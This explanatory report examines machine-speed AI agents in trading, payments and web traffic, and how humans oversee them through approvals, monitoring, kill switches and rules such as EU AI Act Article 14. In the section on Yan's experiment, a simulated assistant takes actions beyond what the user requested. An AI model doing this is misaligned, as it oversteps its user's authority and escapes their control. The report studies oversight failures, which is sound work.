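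OpenAI's agents all worked on one problem for one company, so they were not a machine ecology as Johnson and colleagues use the term. Their result was also unusually easy to check. A computer verified the finished proof, so nobody had to follow the messages that led to it. If thousands of agents with different owners were bargaining over prices, there would be no proof to verify, and some of the harm might happen before anyone looked.

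### How far have agents spread?

As of mid-2026, large financial firms had been slow to let agents trade. In April, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability wrote that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would threaten the financial system as a whole, but she expected the risks to grow, potentially rapidly (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). In a June speech, she said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research (Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*).

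Little had apparently changed by November. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders said they expected to keep their jobs for a while because agents might go rogue and because relationships between people matter in their work. They have an obvious interest in that being true, and neither reason concerns the models' speed. That same month, Klement (2026) wrote in *The downside of AI for investment analysis* that AI-driven investment was not yet a major share of market activity, so researchers have to study its effects through simulations.

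Smaller traders may be adopting agents sooner. Alpaca is a brokerage that lets customers' software trade through an application programming interface (API). Agents made less than 10% of its monthly API calls in late 2025 and 30% in early 2026, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*. Many of these calls may only have been requests for prices or account details, so agents did not necessarily place 30% of the orders.

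In payments, Breeden said in June that consumers and merchants had mainly used agents for recommendations, while people still carried out the transactions. Technology companies, payment systems and shops were working to automate the transactions too. The main unsolved problems were how a user gives an agent permission to make several purchases, and who pays when an agent makes a mistake or is defrauded.

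Web traffic has changed much more. Osmonbekov reports that the internet company Cloudflare attributed 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026 to bots. The security company HUMAN found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown about 80-fold in a year. But agents started from a very low level, and about two-thirds of AI traffic still came from programs that collect text to train models. Programs that copy the same page don't normally react to each other, so most of this traffic isn't the kind of interaction this report is about.

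Slowness doesn't seem to have held agents back in these markets. A holiday booking can take longer than a second, and an investment fund that changes its holdings once a week can wait two minutes for a model to reason. Trust and legal responsibility were the larger obstacles, and firms could remove those without changing the technology.

### What could keep agents slow?

Cost is a weaker obstacle than it seems. Mercury 3's standard price is $0.20 per million tokens read and $0.70 per million written, so a decision that requires reading 2,000 tokens and writing 200 costs about a twentieth of a cent. An agent that made one decision every second of a US trading day would cost about $13. If it had to read a million tokens before every decision, the cost would rise to about $4,700 a day, which a large trading firm could also afford.

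A better argument against machine-speed interaction is that a firm that drops reasoning to save a second may make worse decisions. Lin and Wang found that GPT-5.6 Luna answered 1.13 seconds sooner without reasoning, but its accuracy, ignoring delay, fell from 89.9% to 43.5%. GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy fell less, from 95.8% to 81.9%.

But faster chips let a model do the same amount of reasoning in less time. At the highest speed Hart reports, a model can write 5,000 tokens of reasoning in 1.5 seconds. Competition also affects how much reasoning is worthwhile. An agent that thinks for 30 seconds will act before rivals that need a minute, but after rivals that need only two seconds.

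Companies that provide models also limit how much each customer can use them, and the fastest services are scarce. OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* says that capacity is limited and that the company chooses customers partly by how well their work suits the service. *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports plans to add 100 megawatts of Cerebras-powered computing that should reach up to 3,000 tokens per second.

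A firm can also avoid a provider's limits by running a model such as DiffusionGemma on its own chips. Such limits therefore mainly affect which firms get fast agents first. If only a few firms have them, those firms could gain an advantage like that of the six firms that won most of the London trading races.

Confirmation steps, where they exist, are the most effective way to slow agents down. If a person takes ten seconds to approve each purchase, ten purchases in a row take at least 100 seconds, however fast the agent is. Stock exchanges don't require a person to approve each order. Shopping sites that do ask for confirmation lose some sales because buyers change their minds, so sellers have a reason to remove the step.

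Another reason to expect slower agents is that conventional programs are better at the fastest tasks. A program can decide whether to cancel an out-of-date order by comparing a few numbers, and a language model would add delay without improving the decision. Language models are more useful for interpreting a company announcement or a customer's complaint, which now takes people from several seconds to many minutes. Agents are therefore likely to speed up interactions on that timescale long before they compete with trading programs that act in microseconds.

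### Could slow, complex agents still crowd?

Johnson and colleagues' crowding theory attributes violent price moves to programs that are too simple to have many different strategies. Taken literally, it implies that language-model agents should hardly ever crowd into the same strategy. If each agent considers the last 100 price moves, the model has 2^101 distinct strategies, or about 2.5 million trillion trillion, which is far more than the number of agents in any market.

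But the theory assumes that agents draw their strategies at random from all those available. Agents built on the same language model share the same training, and Johnson's 2026 experiment with seven small models suggests that such agents can crowd.

A small tendency to agree has a large effect in a big population. Suppose N agents each buy or sell one share with equal probability, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ. The standard deviation of buyers minus sellers is then

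σ = √(N × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

With 10,000 independent agents, ρ is 0 and σ is 100. If any two agents make the same choice 50.5% of the time instead of 50%, ρ is 0.01 and σ is about 1,000. If they agree 55% of the time, ρ is 0.1 and σ is about 3,200. In large populations, σ is close to N × √ρ, so the swings grow in proportion to the number of agents. Crowding theory predicts the same growth for simple strategies, but here it comes from similarity between the agents, however complex their strategies are.

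Some evidence suggests that agents with the same model agree much more often than that. QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) describes a study in which Steven Edwards asked a language model to choose shares in the role of each of 100 investors with different philosophies. Just 25 of these investors covered 88% of the choices made by all 100, and the combined choices overlapped by 92% with those the model made when given no role. Most of the chosen shares were in very large technology companies.

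The model chose shares from memory, without fresh data, so agents that did their own research might differ more in their choices. Agents that chose the same shares would crowd in a crash only if they also sold at the same time, perhaps because they had read the same news or had similar limits on losses. Breeden warns that agents with similar responses to the same trigger could make prices more volatile when markets are already under stress.

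Project Logos may provide better evidence. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, runs the project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated financial market in which language-model agents manage portfolios. The researchers plan to compare these agents with managers that follow fixed rules, and to find out which conditions make the agents' decisions more or less alike. They also plan to test how the agents amplify price moves under stress, and to test ways to change the agents' behaviour. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026.

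Project Logos tests similarity more than speed, since portfolio managers can take minutes or days over a decision. That makes it a useful check on the crowding theory. If language-model managers crowd even when they decide slowly and use a lot of information, simple strategies can't be the only cause. The researchers could also compare groups that share one model with groups that use a mixture, running each group with short and long delays.

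Delay should at least change how a crowd of agents affects prices. Trading programs that react within a millisecond of one another can empty an order book before anyone adds new orders. Slow agents' response times would differ by seconds, so their orders would arrive more gradually and other traders would have time to respond. But their selling could also last longer, and in past crashes sustained selling has done more damage than a single burst.

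## What does speed do to human oversight?

Slow agents leave people more time to step in than trading programs do, but extra time helps only if someone is watching and knows what to do. People can oversee an automated system in three ways. A human in the loop must approve each action before the system takes it. A human on the loop watches the system act and can stop it. People can also set limits beforehand and repair damage afterwards, without taking part while the system runs.

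If a person must approve each of a machine's actions, the machine can't act before the person responds, but it has to wait. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people approve or deny 18 actions by a simulated assistant, such as booking a ride or deleting a file. They took an average of 142 seconds to review all 18, or about eight seconds per action. In eight seconds, a trading program that acts every ten microseconds could send 800,000 orders.

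A person on the loop doesn't slow the machine down, but any harm continues until that person intervenes. Limits set in advance work at any speed because a program enforces them. However, people have to choose these limits before they know what will happen.

### How much harm happens before someone stops it?

The harm a system does before people stop it is roughly

H = r × T

Here r is the rate of harm and T is the intervention time. If a faulty program loses $1,000 a second and people need five minutes to stop it, its owner loses $300,000.

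The formula applies to harm that occurs at a steady rate. When harm spreads, as with a computer worm, delay matters much more. If the number of infected machines doubles every minute, one becomes 1,024 in ten minutes but only 32 in five, so stopping the worm in half the time prevents 97% of the infections.

When an event ends before anyone can act, people's response time doesn't affect the outcome. A crash that lasts 25 milliseconds does the same damage whether traders need a second or an hour to respond, so only a rule that is already in place can limit the damage.

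### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its software led to losses of more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The following account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

One of Knight's programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of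 the program without retesting Power Peg. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, they switched on Power Peg, which kept sending new orders to the market long after it had filled the original ones.

Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. This rate is rough because the total loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed these positions.

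The main problem was a lack of clear information, rather than slow reactions. Senior staff saw a large position building in one account as soon as the market opened, but the account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from. Their monitoring screen also fell behind when trading was heavy, and it didn't show each account's limits. The program kept trading while the technology team searched for the cause. At one point, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

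Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening 89 minutes later, Knight's computers sent staff 97 e-mails that named the program and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them before trading began.

At the average rate of loss, Knight would have saved about $85,000 by reacting half a second sooner, and about $400 million by finding the cause in five minutes instead of 45. An automatic limit could have saved more, but Knight had not connected the account's $2 million limit on its total position to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the program in about a second, although a limit that low might also have interrupted ordinary trading.

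Knight's staff could in principle have disconnected the program without knowing what was wrong with it. But this would have stopped legitimate orders too, and they had no procedure for deciding when to do it. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Such guidance shortens intervention time because people can act before they understand the fault.

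### Why supervising a machine is hard

Knight's staff noticed the positions quickly because they were very large. People often miss less obvious signs, especially after watching for a long time. In a 1948 study, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in equal steps and press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

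Reliable automation can make supervision worse. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues tested this in 1993 by having people perform simulated flight tasks while an automated system monitored the engines. People caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. People who only had to watch the engines did much better, which suggests that the others had put their attention where they thought it was needed.

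Drivers of partly automated cars usually turn the wheel or brake within a few seconds of an alert, but take much longer to regain full control. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. On a motorway, a car travels about a kilometre in that time.

Expertise only partly protects people from trusting a machine too much. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists judged 82% of the scans correctly when the ratings were right, but only 46% when the ratings were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The radiologists did not have to keep up with a machine, so more time alone would probably not have solved the problem.

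### How often do people check what AI agents do?

Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, provide recent evidence about human oversight. Many of these agents ask for permission before they act. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks.

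Most requests are for safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests, a decline similar to the one Mackworth found.

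Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check. The testers were also in a test environment, where they may have cared less about damage than on their own computers. Even so, the rate was so low that many users would probably miss a dangerous command in real work too.

Experienced users tend to move from approving an agent's actions to watching them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after about 750 sessions. Over the same period, users go from interrupting the agent at about 5% of steps to about 9%. Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, but the figures don't show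 whether they step in soon enough.

Developers who carefully check an agent's code don't always check its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. An action can cause harm that never appears in the code, such as deleting data or exposing a password. The sample was not representative, and developers may have overstated how careful they are.

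Requests can also be too obscure to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't make the consequences clear. For example, a short command to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. These counts come only from cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often unreviewed actions cause harm.

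In all these cases, the agent would have waited as long as the user wanted. Oversight was difficult because the agent made many requests and left information out of them. Faster agents would make this worse by producing more requests per hour, which would give users more reason to switch approval off.

### Moving control into rules

When people can't approve or watch every action, they can write rules for a program to enforce. Stock markets use several, including trading halts, kill switches and deliberate delays.

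American exchanges introduced a safeguard called "limit up-limit down" after the Flash Crash of 2010. For the shares of most large companies, it normally blocks trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for at least five minutes. The limit acts at machine speed, and the pause gives people time to investigate. During the crash itself, futures trading paused for only five seconds, which was long enough for buyers' programs to return but not for a person to work out what was happening.

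A 5% price limit doesn't prevent most mini flash crashes. The ones that Golub and colleagues examined averaged 2.45%, so a typical one wouldn't reach the limit. A tighter limit would catch more of them but would also interrupt many ordinary price moves.

A kill switch stops one firm instead of the whole market. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. Cancelling orders would have helped Knight only a little, because its program was making about 1,500 trades a second and would have replaced them with new ones. Knight needed a switch that also blocked new orders, and even that would have left it with the shares it had already bought.

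A deliberate delay changes which machine acts first. IEX, an American exchange, uses coiled fibre to delay incoming orders by 350 microseconds. Its own computers receive prices from other exchanges without this delay, so they can update certain waiting orders before a fast trader can exploit their outdated prices. This protects slower traders from faster ones, but it gives people no time to intervene, since a person takes about 660 times as long to press a button in response to a flash of light.

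Johnson warned in 2017 that regulators could not assume that delays in such a network would be independent. Delayed messages can arrive in bunches, as in the Suncor example. But the Suncor data predate the IEX delay, so they don't show its effect. A fixed delay holds up every message by the same amount, so the gaps between them don't change. Bunching requires unequal delays, which could arise if other exchanges added delays of different lengths or if some messages took a route without a delay.

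### Rules cover the cases their authors foresaw

Knight had several automatic controls, but none of them covered this fault. One limited how far an order's price could be from the current market price, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, which included the 212 that caused the losses. Another shut down certain strategies in one trading group when losses grew too large, but the faulty program was not part of that group.

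Knight could have looked for such gaps after an earlier accident. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but according to the SEC, it didn't consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems.

Rules that limit total effects require less foresight than rules designed to catch particular faults. To decide how large a position it could afford, Knight did not need to foresee that an old function would be reactivated. The SEC criticised Knight for having no firm-wide limit that automatically blocked orders. Such a limit still needs timely measurements, and Knight's position monitor was least accurate when trading was heaviest.

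People can also set rules that settle very little in advance. In Yan's experiment, another group of 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later.

The people who had set rules then did worse than those who had to approve every action. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who approved each action blocked about 60% of these, while the rule-setters blocked about 40%. This was mainly because the rule-setters approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the other group. Perhaps they felt the rules had already protected them.

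The result is weak evidence against preset limits themselves, because people rarely chose rules that set a firm limit. "Never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions without anyone having to make a decision at the time. The groups were also not fully randomised, since Yan assigned all the later recruits to the group that set rules. Five of the 18 actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically. All five were part of the assigned task in this test, but in real use an unforeseen action could be harmful.

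A rule can also work as intended in one case but cause trouble when it is triggered in many at once. On 24 August 2015, limit up-limit down caused nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 American shares and funds. Traders normally judge the value of an exchange-traded fund from the prices of the shares it holds. Many of those shares were paused or had not yet opened, so traders had less information to help them correct the fund's price. The counters that disconnected Virginia's data centres were similar, since each made sense for its own site.

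Stopping an automated system is not always safe. Traders who withdrew in the 2010 crash and power plants that disconnected in Spain protected themselves but made things worse for everyone else. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance when a system should stop and what it should do when it stops.

### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the broadest legal duty of human oversight. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or the safe operation of the electricity supply. Under the text as of 27 July 2026, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for unexpected behaviour, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with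 a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly puts people "on the loop", meaning that they monitor a system and can intervene but don't approve each decision. It requires approval of individual decisions only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two people must then separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control.

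Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no time limit for stopping a system, so a stop button satisfies the stopping requirement even if the system can do all its harm in half a second, before anyone can press it. But the article also requires oversight to be effective and suited to the system's risks and autonomy, so a regulator could argue that a very fast system needs automatic limits as well.

The article is in force, but its duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, delayed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because European standards bodies missed their deadlines for the technical standards that companies are supposed to follow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in an annex to the act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

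The act also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. Awareness may also not be enough. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review. They may have used agents more, but knowing about the problems evidently didn't make them careful.

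Share trading is not on the act's list of high-risk uses, but older EU rules cover it. Article 16 of the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, the British copy of those rules, requires firms to monitor all their algorithmic trading in real time while they are sending orders. Their systems must produce an alert within five seconds of a problem. Knight averaged about 7,400 unwanted trades every five seconds, and a mini flash crash ends before the alert is due. The rules are better suited to problems that last for minutes.

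Having a person submit each order doesn't necessarily exempt a firm from the rules on algorithmic trading. In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published nonbinding guidance for national regulators. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* reports ESMA's view that trading can still count as algorithmic when a person intervenes before an order goes out, because the algorithm may have set the order's terms. ESMA says the guidance also covers the use of AI in trading.

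American policy on autonomous weapons is less specific about what people must do. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. It also exempts some defensive systems from an extra review by senior officials. These include systems that intercept missiles arriving too fast, or in numbers too large, for people to handle one by one. An operator must still supervise these systems, but their speed is one reason for allowing them to select targets themselves.

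| Rules | What people must be able to do | Approval of each action? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Only for remote biometric identification |
| EU algorithmic-trading rules | Monitor trading in real time and cancel waiting orders | No |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Exercise "appropriate" judgment over the use of force | No |

Breeden, of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic". None of these rules generally requires a human in the loop. She suggested studying whether markets need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches, which could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash.

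Breeden objected to approving every action, which leaves room for approving a few important ones. Anthropic's figures offer some support for this approach, since users rejected plans about 13 times as often as individual commands. They may have read the plans more carefully, but people can also reject a plan as a matter of taste, and few have strong preferences about a routine command. A person who approves one large payment a day is also less likely to tire of the requests than one who approves hundreds of small actions.

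### How much control do people keep?

People still choose which systems to run, and they usually have much longer than a few seconds to decide. Knight installed its new code over several days, and the SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have revealed that a server had been missed and prevented the losses.

This kind of control is weaker over a machine ecology than over a single program. Each firm can test its own software, but no firm chooses the mix of programs in the market or knows what its rivals will run tomorrow. Competition also discourages caution, since a firm that spends an extra month on testing may lose business to one that doesn't. Exchanges and regulators are better placed to set limits on the mix as a whole.

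People can also undo some of the damage. After the 2010 crash, American exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at the most extreme prices. But cancellation rules generally apply only to trades at clearly wrong prices. After Knight's failure, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, because most of Knight's trades were made at fairly normal prices.

Cancelling trades can harm traders who did nothing wrong. Suppose a trader buys shares cheaply during a crash and immediately sells them elsewhere for a profit. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader has sold shares without owning them and may have to buy them back at a higher price. Traders who fear this may stay out of the next crash, when buyers are most needed. In other fields, cancellation may be impossible. Nobody can undo a missile strike, and grid operators can restore power after a blackout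 but can't undo the harm the outage caused.

When Wu and colleagues asked what would justify giving agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents that stay within limits, show what they are doing or can reverse their actions. If an agent's actions can be reversed, people can undo some of the harm even if they intervene no faster. For example, if an agent moves files to a temporary folder instead of deleting them, its user has days to notice a mistake.

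Some failures of oversight have little to do with speed. Knight's staff had almost an hour and a half to act on the warning e-mails before trading began. Or suppose an AI agent sends a false report to a public office, and the company running the agent doesn't find out for two months. The delay would have been almost the same if the agent had taken a whole day to write the report. Regular checks of the agent's activity could catch such a mistake much sooner, provided someone is assigned to read the results.
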